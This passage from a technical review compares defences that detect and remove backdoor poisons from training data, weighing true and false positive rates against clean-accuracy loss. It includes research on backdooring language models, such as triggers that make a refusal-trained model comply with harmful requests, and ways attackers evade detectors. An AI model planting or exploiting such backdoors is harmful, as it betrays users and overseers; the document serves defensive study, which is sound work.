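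The method assumes that a model can still fit the poisoned samples after it has lost the ability to classify ordinary images. An attacker can weaken this assumption by making the backdoor depend on ordinary features. In one such attack, the trigger shifts each image to the class after its original one, so the model has to recognise the original class to output the attacker's label. The TPR fell to 86.6%, with an FPR of 2.2%. Another attack uses rotation as the trigger and adds nothing to the image. Its TPR was 83.6%, with an FPR of 2.8%.

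### Anti-Backdoor Learning and ASSET

Other methods look at how quickly or how well a model learns each sample. Anti-Backdoor Learning (2021), or ABL, needs no trusted images. It assumes that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, and it exaggerates the difference with a modified loss:

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

While a sample's ordinary loss $\ell$ is above the threshold $\gamma$, training lowers it. Below $\gamma$ the sign flips, so training raises it. Samples that the model learns slowly therefore stay near $\gamma$, while the loss of quickly learned ones can drop well below it. After 20 passes through the data, ABL takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as suspected poisons and trains the model to unlearn them. This unlearning step needs only some of the poisons.

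Removing a fixed 1% of a dataset would have the same weakness as removing any other fixed share. At a poison rate of 5%, it could catch at most a fifth of the poisons. Yet *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense* (Chen, Wu and Zhou, 2024) retested ABL on seven attacks and reports an average TPR of 90.6% and an FPR of 1.07%. Its figures imply that ABL removed between 5.0% and 6.5% of the data for the patch, blending, Trojan and dynamic attacks, which all had a poison rate of 5%. The researchers must have raised the share close to the true poison rate, which a defender would not know.

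The threshold $\gamma$ is also hard to choose. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the right value varies with the attack, because models learn some triggers faster than others. For their comparison, they tried six values and kept the one that worked best.

Poisons sometimes have a higher loss than clean images. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues recorded losses during training for two attacks. The first was a backdoor that, like TaCT, works only on images from a single source class, and its poisons often had a higher loss than clean images. The second was Narcissus, a clean-label attack that builds its trigger from features of the target class and needs only 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Its poisons had a higher loss throughout training, so a defender who removed low-loss images would remove only clean ones.

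ASSET (2023) uses a reference set of trusted images to make poisoned samples stand out. As Gao and colleagues describe it, ASSET first trains a model to lower a loss on the trusted images, then to raise the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel for clean samples, but only the second applies to poisoned samples, so they should end up with a high loss. In Gao and colleagues' tests, ASSET caught 90.7% of the Narcissus poisons with an FPR of 1.5%. It caught 73.4% of the source-specific backdoor's poisons with an FPR of 37.5%, and flagged 37.0% of the images in unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to ASSET's assumption that the dataset contains poison.

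### PIPD and HARVEY

A first sorting by loss can be useful even if it is poor, provided that later steps improve it. PIPD, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, begins with ABL's modified loss. It takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probable poisons and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It then looks inside the network for channels (individual features that a layer computes) that respond unusually strongly to the probable poisons. For channel $i$ it computes

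$$d_i = \max_{x \in P} f_i(x) - (\mu_i + 3\sigma_i)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$, $P$ is the set of probable poisons, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the probably clean images. PIPD picks the channels with the largest $d_i$ in each layer, adds up their responses for every image in the dataset, and splits the totals into a high group and a low group.

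The low group joins the probably clean images, and the process repeats for eight iterations. With more clean images, PIPD estimates $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ better and picks more suitable channels. In a test at a poison rate of 20%, the FPR averaged about 30% after the first iteration and fell steadily in later ones.

PIPD had an average TPR of 99.95% and an average FPR of 0.06% over seven attacks. On six of them, its TPR was 100.00% and its FPR was 0.00%, which no other method in this comparison approached. Two of the other methods had FPRs near 48% because they always treat half of the dataset as suspect.

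These results come from conditions that favour detection. The dirty-label attacks used a poison rate of 5%, which put 2,500 poisons in CIFAR-10, whereas most of the attacks by Qi and colleagues used 150. With 150, at least 70% of PIPD's probable poisons would be clean. Chen and colleagues tested mixtures with up to 80% clean images, and the TPR stayed above 99.6% with an FPR of at most 0.62%, but the poison rate in the dataset was still 5%. Chen and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the data contains poison. PIPD always splits the dataset into two groups, so it would flag clean samples even if the dataset contained no poison.

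HARVEY, by Zhao and Wressnegger, reverses the aim of most training-time defences by training a model to be as good as possible at the backdoor and as bad as possible at everything else. The work appears in a conference paper and in a longer version from 2026 that adds appendices.

HARVEY starts from an ordinary model and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect. It trains a new model on this half, then spends one pass making the model unlearn the other half. The new model sorts the full dataset again, and the most suspicious half of what it flags becomes the training set for the next of 20 rounds. The loss is

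$$C\,(1 - p_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. HARVEY flags a sample if its loss is below $C/2$, or in other words if the model gives its label a probability above one half.

By the last round the model is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most of that class's clean images. HARVEY therefore uses the first-round model, which can still recognise ordinary images, to recheck the flagged samples and return those that look clean.

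Zhao and Wressnegger report precision and recall for HARVEY instead of the FPR. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, recall averaged 99.7% and precision 66.0%. For the simple patch attack, with 5,000 poisons, recall was 100% and precision 55.7%. HARVEY therefore flagged about 8,980 images, of which 3,980 were clean, for an FPR of 8.8%. If these clean images all belonged to the target class, that class lost almost nine tenths of its clean images. The reported figures imply an FPR of 3.4% to 8.8% across the six attacks on CIFAR-10, and at most 1.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

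An attacker can also exploit HARVEY's tendency to flag samples that are easy to learn. In an appendix, Zhao and Wressnegger fill part of the dataset with copies of one clean picture of an aeroplane, which the model learns about as easily as a trigger. The F1 score for the Trojan attack fell from 85.4% to 57.9%. HARVEY still caught nearly all the poisoned samples, so the drop came from false positives. Some of these were presumably the aeroplane copies, and removing those loses nothing useful.

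### Telltale

Gao and colleagues' method, Telltale, uses the history of each sample's loss during training. The defender trains a model in the ordinary way and records every sample's loss after each pass through the data. Telltale keeps only the losses recorded after training has settled down, for instance from passes 93 to 120. A small neural network compresses each sample's record, and a Fourier transform converts the result into the strengths and phases of its regular fluctuations. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups samples that lie in dense regions. Unlike 2-means, DBSCAN can find a single group, so Telltale can leave an unpoisoned dataset intact.

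| Test | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patch, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Source-specific backdoor, ImageNet | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| No poison, CIFAR-10 | – | 1.24% |

Gao and colleagues state that the FPR was at most 0.61% in all their evaluations. The last two rows contradict this, although 1.24% is still low for a method without a reference set. Against Narcissus, Telltale caught 24 of the 25 poisons and flagged about 305 clean images.

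The low FPR seems to require every step. In tests with a simple backdoor, removing the compression raised the FPR to 35.3%, and removing the Fourier transform raised it to 40.1%. Part of these increases may be an artefact of DBSCAN's fixed radius, which defines what counts as near. Both steps change the scale of the numbers, so a radius that suits the full method may not suit the reduced ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with a method that always makes two groups, it flagged 51% of an unpoisoned dataset.

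In the WaNet test, Telltale flagged 104 clean images, 61 of which the trained model misclassified. It missed 67 poisoned images, and the backdoor did not work on 40 of them. The wrongly flagged clean images were therefore mostly hard to classify, and many of the missed poisoned images may have done little harm.

### Retests of confusion training

Confusion training has done much worse in other researchers' hands. The first two rows are averages of the results by Qi and colleagues.

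| Test | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 11 attacks | 99.0% | 1.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, traffic signs, 9 attacks | 98.9% | 1.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 12 attacks | 80.3% | 2.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, 9 attacks | 62.0% | 1.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, 9 attacks | 87.0% | 1.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, source-specific backdoor | 96.8% | 2.4% |
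| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10, no poison | – | 6.6% |

Yang and colleagues report runs in which confusion training missed nearly every poisoned sample, as do Lin and colleagues on imbalanced data. Qi and colleagues had no such failures with ResNet18.

The choice of attack explains some of the difference. Narcissus builds its trigger from features of the target class, and the trusted images contain those features too. Giving the trusted images wrong labels may therefore destroy the backdoor along with everything else, which would leave the poisons no easier to fit than clean images. But the poison rate for Narcissus was also only 0.05%, half the lowest rate that Qi and colleagues tried, and their TPR had already fallen slightly at 0.1% for several attacks. The test by Gao and colleagues cannot separate the two causes.

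Yang and colleagues found that confusion training missed many poisoned samples but produced few false positives, which looks more like a failure of class screening than an effect of their small reference set. The method uses a fixed threshold to decide whether a class looks attacked, and the target class may have fallen just short of it in the failed runs. A low poison rate cannot explain the results, because Yang and colleagues mostly used 1% or 5%. Their smaller reference set, with 30 images per class, is not an obvious explanation either, because when Qi and colleagues cut theirs to a similar size, false positives multiplied and few poisoned samples were missed.

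Poor tuning could cause such failures. The method has a weight, a number of steps, a learning rate, five subset sizes and a screening threshold, and settings chosen for CIFAR-10 may not suit a dataset with 100 classes. All three retests come from researchers presenting a rival method, who had little reason to tune these settings as carefully as their own. A defender would also struggle to tune them, because without knowing which samples are poisoned, they could not tell whether an adjustment had helped.

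## What lost clean data and missed poisons cost

Qi and colleagues retrained the same network on the data that each detector in their comparison left behind. The resulting clean accuracy and ASR show how much false positives and missed poisons matter.

### Discarded data and clean accuracy

The effect of false positives is easiest to see on unpoisoned data, where every image removed is clean. A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 94.1%. After cleansing, it did worse:

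| Method | Removes images from | FPR | Clean accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency filter | any class | 0.8% | 93.7% | 0.4 |
| SentiNet | any class | 5.0% | 93.4% | 0.7 |
| STRIP | any class | 10.3% | 92.8% | 1.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | every class | 15.0% | 91.3% | 2.8 |
| Confusion training, 2,000 trusted images | suspected classes | 2.2% | 92.2% | 1.9 |
| SCAn | suspected classes | 2.4% | 92.8% | 1.3 |
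| Activation Clustering | suspected classes | 3.5% | 91.6% | 2.5 |
| SPECTRE | suspected classes | 7.5% | 92.0% | 2.1 |
| Confusion training, 250 trusted images | suspected classes | 12.5% | 92.1% | 2.0 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the FPR rises for the first four methods, but is hardly related to it for the other five, which all lose at least 1.3 points. Activation Clustering discarded about a third as many images as STRIP but lost almost twice as much accuracy.

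The likely reason is that the methods discard different kinds of images. Activation Clustering's 1,750 false positives may have been 35% of a single class, and they would resemble each other because the method removes a whole cluster. If the cluster was, for example, birds on the ground, the retrained network might no longer recognise such birds. If it misclassified 70% of them, accuracy would fall by about 25 points for that class and 2.5 points across all ten classes. STRIP flags clean images whose predictions stay the same after blending, so these are probably typical, easily recognised images, and the dataset has plenty more like them. Qi and colleagues do not report accuracy by class, so this explanation is a guess.

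Results from three attacks with large numbers of poisons support the same conclusion. In these tests, Spectral Signatures removed images from all ten classes, while SPECTRE removed them only from the five classes that looked most suspicious.

| Attack | Accuracy with no defence | Spectral Signatures: FPR / accuracy | SPECTRE: FPR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 93.8% | 28.6% / 90.1% | 13.3% / 89.7% |
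| ISSBA | 93.7% | 28.7% / 90.5% | 9.3% / 89.8% |
| WaNet | 93.0% | 48.0% / 87.4% | 22.7% / 87.4% |

SPECTRE discarded less than half as much clean data as Spectral Signatures but lost at least as much accuracy. Under the WaNet attack, both methods removed nearly half of the clean images in each class they filtered. Spectral Signatures filtered all ten classes, so they stayed similar in size. SPECTRE filtered only five, leaving them smaller than the other five, and networks trained on classes of unequal size tend to favour the larger ones.

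Small differences in these tables mean little. In five CIFAR-10 tests, SCAn removed no clean samples (an FPR of zero), yet the retrained network was 0.3 to 0.9 points less accurate than the undefended one. That drop must come from removing the poisons or from differences between training runs.

Discarding a large share of the clean data can reduce accuracy only slightly. Under the adaptive blending attack, confusion training with 250 trusted images discarded 21.4% of the clean data, and accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.0% for the undefended network. With 2,000 trusted images, it discarded only 3.5%, and accuracy was 92.8%. Keeping the extra 18% of the clean data therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point. On the traffic signs, the frequency filter discarded 34.4% of an unpoisoned dataset, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.7%.

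Qi and colleagues suggest that a high false positive rate may be tolerable for larger datasets, where the remaining samples are still enough to train a good model. They connect this to research on dataset pruning, which shows that many training samples can be removed without making the model much less accurate. Large datasets contain many similar samples, and the thousandth ordinary picture of a truck adds little to the first 999.

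Dataset pruning is only partly comparable to poison removal. Someone pruning a dataset tries to keep the samples the model needs, while a poison detector may remove the unusual samples that have no substitute. A small dataset also has fewer redundant samples to lose. Average accuracy can hide serious damage to a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of the test images and accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, which is no more than the unexplained differences above.

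Removing some false positives improves the data. Huang and colleagues found a backdoor that nobody had planted in CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned images, and a popular open-source model had learned it. A detector that removed the image-caption pairs carrying this backdoor would still score worse, because those pairs are counted as clean.

### Accuracy in the attacked class

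Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the target class alone, which most studies omit. They retrained on the data that SCR left and compared the result with three controls: removing as many images from each class as SCR did, but at random; removing all the poisoned images and only those; and training on the original dataset, before any poisoning.

| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy | ASR |
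|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 94.58% | 92.55% | 93.56% |
| | SCR | 94.61% | 92.95% | 0.54% |
| | Perfect removal | 94.87% | 95.26% | 1.11% |
| | Never poisoned | 94.97% | 92.80% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 74.34% | 74.78% | 66.52% |
| | SCR | 74.75% | 86.33% | 0.08% |
| | Perfect removal | 74.62% | 89.89% | 0.20% |
| | Never poisoned | 74.54% | 87.00% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 62.87% | 67.56% | 59.59% |
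| | SCR | 63.11% | 85.78% | 0.12% |
| | Perfect removal | 62.98% | 88.22% | 1.12% |
| | Never poisoned | 62.96% | 82.00% | – |

The fairest measure of the harm from SCR's false positives is the accuracy gap between SCR and perfect removal. In the target class, this gap is 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. The effect on overall accuracy is very small, since one class is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set and a two-hundredth of the Tiny ImageNet one. The target-class gaps are surprisingly small given that SCR discards up to 20%, 43% and 46% of the class's clean images on average. They are also far below the 25 points suggested above for Activation Clustering, perhaps because SCR removes a more varied selection of images than a clustering method does.

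The never-poisoned control is less useful than it looks. On Tiny ImageNet, it scores 6 points below perfect removal in the target class, although it has at least as much clean data. That class has only 50 test images, so the gap is about three images.

Comparing SCR with random removal also exaggerates its advantage in the target class. The CIFAR-100 patch attack added 2,500 poisons to a class of about 500 clean images, and SCR removed roughly 2,730 images from that class. Removing the same number at random leaves fewer than 50 clean images, and this shortage is mostly why the control has low target-class accuracy.

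SCR's ASR is lower than perfect removal's on all three datasets, probably because of its false positives. A network trained on fewer examples of the target class predicts that class less often, including by mistake on triggered images.

Clean accuracy can also fall because the defender removed the poisons. Li and colleagues tested this with Shadowcast, an attack that uses plausible-looking image-text pairs to teach models to describe one concept as another. TraceGuard lowered clean accuracy from 90.2% to 72.0%. When they removed only the poisons TraceGuard had detected and kept every clean pair, accuracy was 69.7%, so the drop evidently came from losing poisoned pairs that had helped with the ordinary task, rather than from false positives. With another attack, TokenSwap, removing the detected poisons raised clean accuracy from 55.0% to 93.9%.

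### How many missed poisons are too many

A high TPR does not guarantee a low ASR. In the table, the number of poisons left is calculated from the TPR and the number of poisons in each attack, which was 150 for the adaptive patch attack on CIFAR-10 and about 390 for the blended picture attack on the traffic signs. All figures are from Qi and colleagues, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Method | TPR | Poisons left | ASR after retraining |
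|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive patch, CIFAR-10 | Confusion training, 250 trusted images | 84.3% | 24 | 0.6% |
| | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 33 | 1.1% |
| | Frequency filter | 65.3% | 52 | 98.5% |
| Blended picture, traffic signs | SPECTRE | 98.7% | 5 | 14.6% |
| | SCAn | 95.5% | 18 | 37.0% |
| | Activation Clustering | 95.6% | 17 | 71.8% |
| | Spectral Signatures | 93.7% | 25 | 72.9% |

SPECTRE eliminated the backdoor despite missing more than a fifth of the adaptive patch poisons, but when it missed only about 1% of the blended ones, the backdoor still worked on one in seven triggered signs. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was only 2.0% even though SCAn left about 300 of the 2,500 poisons.

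In the adaptive patch attack, the backdoor seems to fail with 33 poisons and work almost perfectly with 52. The steep change may also depend on which poisons survived. Each training image in this attack carries one of four patches, and a frequency filter could catch three kinds and miss the fourth. The remaining poisons would then all carry the same patch, which the network could learn more easily than a mixture. Something similar could explain why SCAn and Activation Clustering had nearly the same TPR on the traffic signs but very different ASRs, although one bad run could also skew an average over three.

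Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the missed poisons in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP through its captions. TraceGuard had caught 91.3% of the poisons. They used the true labels to build several versions of the dataset and trained one model on each:

| Removed before training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| Clean pairs chosen at random | 94.4% | 84.7% |
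| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% | 81.6% |
| Only the poisons TraceGuard flagged | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| All poisons | 1.6% | 84.7% |

Removing nine tenths of the poisons lowered the attack success rate by 2 percentage points, and removing the last tenth lowered it by another 77. If there were 900 poisons in total, which fits the reported rates, about 78 were enough to keep the backdoor working.

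The table also suggests that false positives can strengthen a surviving backdoor, since removing clean pairs raises the poisons' share of the remaining data. The evidence is weak. In the main experiment, the same attack had an ASR of 93.1% with nothing removed, so the ASRs of two undefended models differed by as much as the supposed effect. In another attack, randomly removing clean pairs lowered the ASR from 94.3% to 76.0%.

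*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* examines whether a poison's share of the training data matters at all. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, varying the model size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but 100 were too few.

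The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned an already trained model to refuse harmful requests and included poisons that taught it to comply when a trigger appeared. The ASR depended mostly on the number of poisons, regardless of the amount of clean data. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and it took more poisons to implant a backdoor when they were packed densely into the same training batches.

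These experiments did not involve any cleansing, but they suggest a better target for it than a fixed TPR. If an attacker plants $k$ poisons and the backdoor fails with $m$ or fewer, the defender needs

$$\text{TPR} \ge 1 - \frac{m}{k}$$

With $m = 100$, a TPR of 60% is enough against 250 poisons, but 1,000 poisons require 90% and 10,000 require 99%. An attacker who can easily add more poisons can therefore beat a detector with an excellent TPR, unless adding more makes them easier to detect. For image classifiers, $m$ can be much smaller than 100, as the blended traffic signs show. Because $m$ also varies with the trigger, a defender facing an unknown attack can't look it up.

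*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error directly, though not in a backdoor attack. The researchers fine-tuned language models on examples, most of which combined a wanted behaviour with an unwanted one, such as flattery or dangerous medical advice. These came with a prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model would learn to show it only on request. A small set of clean examples had ordinary prompts. The researchers then put some examples in the wrong group and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly the unwanted behaviour appeared without being requested.

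| Share of the group swapped | Unwanted examples treated as clean | Clean examples treated as unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

The first kind of error corresponds to a missed poison and the second to a false positive. The gap is even wider than the table shows, because the clean group was smaller, so a 5% error meant about 60 misplaced training examples in the middle column and 188 in the last. The misplaced clean examples stayed in the training data, so this experiment did not measure the harm from discarding them. The errors were also random, whereas a real detector would tend to misplace particular kinds of example.

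### A cut-off based on costs

If a defender can put a price on each error, a standard calculation gives the best cut-off. Let $c_F$ be the cost of discarding a clean sample and $c_M$ the cost of missing a poisoned one. For $N$ samples with poison rate $p$, the expected cost is

$$c_M\,pN\,(1-\text{TPR}) + c_F\,(1-p)N\,\text{FPR}$$

Lowering the cut-off reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest where a tiny further change would save as much as it costs, which happens when

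$$\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{(1-p)\,c_F}{p\,c_M}$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The defender should keep lowering the cut-off as long as catching one more poison means losing fewer than $c_M/c_F$ clean samples.

Take the running example of 150 poisons among 50,000 images, with normally distributed scores whose means are four standard deviations apart. The slope at a cut-off $t$, measured in standard deviations above the clean mean, is then $e^{4t-8}$, which gives these results for two cost ratios:

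| Cost of a miss, in clean samples | Slope | Best cut-off $t$ | TPR | FPR | Poisons left | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.30 | 95.5% | 1.1% | 7 | about 530 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 1.15 | 99.8% | 12.5% | 0.3 on average | about 6,250 |

Both rows apply only if the dataset is poisoned. If the defender thinks only one dataset in a hundred is poisoned, the expected harm from misses is a hundred times smaller, while the number of false positives stays about the same. A miss as harmful as losing 10,000 clean samples then justifies roughly the cut-off in the first row.

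The calculation needs the poison rate and the ROC curve, and the defender knows neither. A more serious problem is that it assumes every missed poison does the same harm. In ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons, which the calculation would count as 91% of the possible benefit, but the attack success rate hardly changed.

Suppose instead that the backdoor works with more than 40 poisons and fails with fewer, which would fit the adaptive patch results. In the running example, a TPR of 80% leaves about 30 poisons and loses only 40 clean images. The cut-off in the second row discards over 150 times as many clean images for almost no further benefit. But if the attacker had planted 1,500 poisons, the defender would need a TPR of 98% to leave only 30, and would lose about 1,250 clean images. A defender who could not get below 40 poisons would do better to discard nothing, because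 removing only some of the poisons would lose clean data and leave the backdoor intact.

The harm from false positives is not proportional to their number either. Discarding 1,750 images with Activation Clustering did more harm than discarding roughly 5,150 with STRIP. A defender can still use the formula to see how strongly the best cut-off depends on the harm each kind of error does, but its results are reliable only to the extent that all errors of the same kind are equally harmful.

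### Ways to discard less

Defenders can also reduce the harm from false positives with several alternatives to deleting the flagged samples, each of which requires something that deletion does not.

*DATAELIXIR*, by Zhou, Lv and colleagues, repairs suspicious images using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. It adds noise to each training image, which tends to destroy the trigger, and then restores the picture with the diffusion model. It repeats this five times and uses the backdoored network to label ten of the intermediate images from each round. If a picture of a bird carries a trigger for "aeroplane", its label should change from "aeroplane" to "bird" during this process. The method then looks for the class with unusually many such changes, replaces the suspicious images in that class with restored ones, and relabels them.

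At a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the TPR averaged 97.9% and the FPR 1.3%. The retrained model had an ASR of 1.5%, and its clean accuracy of 93.4% was slightly higher than without any defence. Repair turns most of the 5,000 poisons into useful training images, which removal can't do. Zhou and colleagues count an image as flagged if its label changed, so a false positive is a clean image that stays in the dataset, probably with a wrong label, which may be worse than losing the image.

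The defender also needs a diffusion model trained on similar images. When the model was trained on faces, the FPR rose to 3.5–6.8% and clean accuracy fell to around 90%. When it was trained on images containing the same patch trigger, the backdoor remained, with an ASR of 99.8%, presumably because the diffusion model had learned to restore the patch.

**Training without the labels.** An image with an unreliable label can still help a network learn what images look like. DBD, one of the methods Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, first trains on all the images without labels, so the network cannot connect the trigger with the target class. It then uses labels only for the samples it classifies as clean. A false positive therefore loses only its label, which should do less harm than deleting the whole sample.

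This approach needs a training method that works well without labels and a trusted group with very few poisons. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, DBD had a clean accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 28.8% on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR was 98.4%. DBD was a competing method in that paper, so better tuning might have improved its results. But its TPR on Tiny ImageNet was 95.9%, so with 10,000 poisons, about 400 would be missed and keep their labels.

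**Unlearning.** Anti-Backdoor Learning trains a model to forget a group of suspected poisons, and it can work even when that group misses many of them. On one CIFAR-10 attack that hides its trigger in low image frequencies, Zhou and colleagues found that the method caught only half of the poisons but still lowered the ASR to 1.0%. The group does need to contain few clean images, because unlearning a clean image damages the model more directly than leaving it out of training. A defender who plans to unlearn should therefore set a strict cut-off that flags few samples, while a looser one is usually acceptable for deletion.

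The method depends on finding at least some of the right samples, and it often fails to do so. Against the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks in Qi and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the attack success rate below 20% in four cases and left it above 95% in five. Clean accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 92.4%. The defender must also control training, and ends up with a repaired model instead of a dataset that others can use.

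**Human review.** A person can look at the flagged samples and return the clean ones. If the reviewer recognises a share $r$ of the clean samples and wrongly returns a share $w$ of the poisoned ones, the final rates are

$$\text{FPR} \times (1-r) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{TPR} \times (1-w)$$

Review can therefore raise precision but not the TPR. At five seconds per image, checking the 2,640 images flagged in the running example at a 5% FPR would take under four hours. For the clean-label attack in Huang and colleagues' tests, someone would have to check about 260,000 image-caption pairs, which would take about 360 hours at the same rate.

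The reviewer must also be able to see what is wrong with a poisoned sample. In a clean-label attack with a faint trigger, even a careful reviewer would return most of the poisoned samples to the training set.
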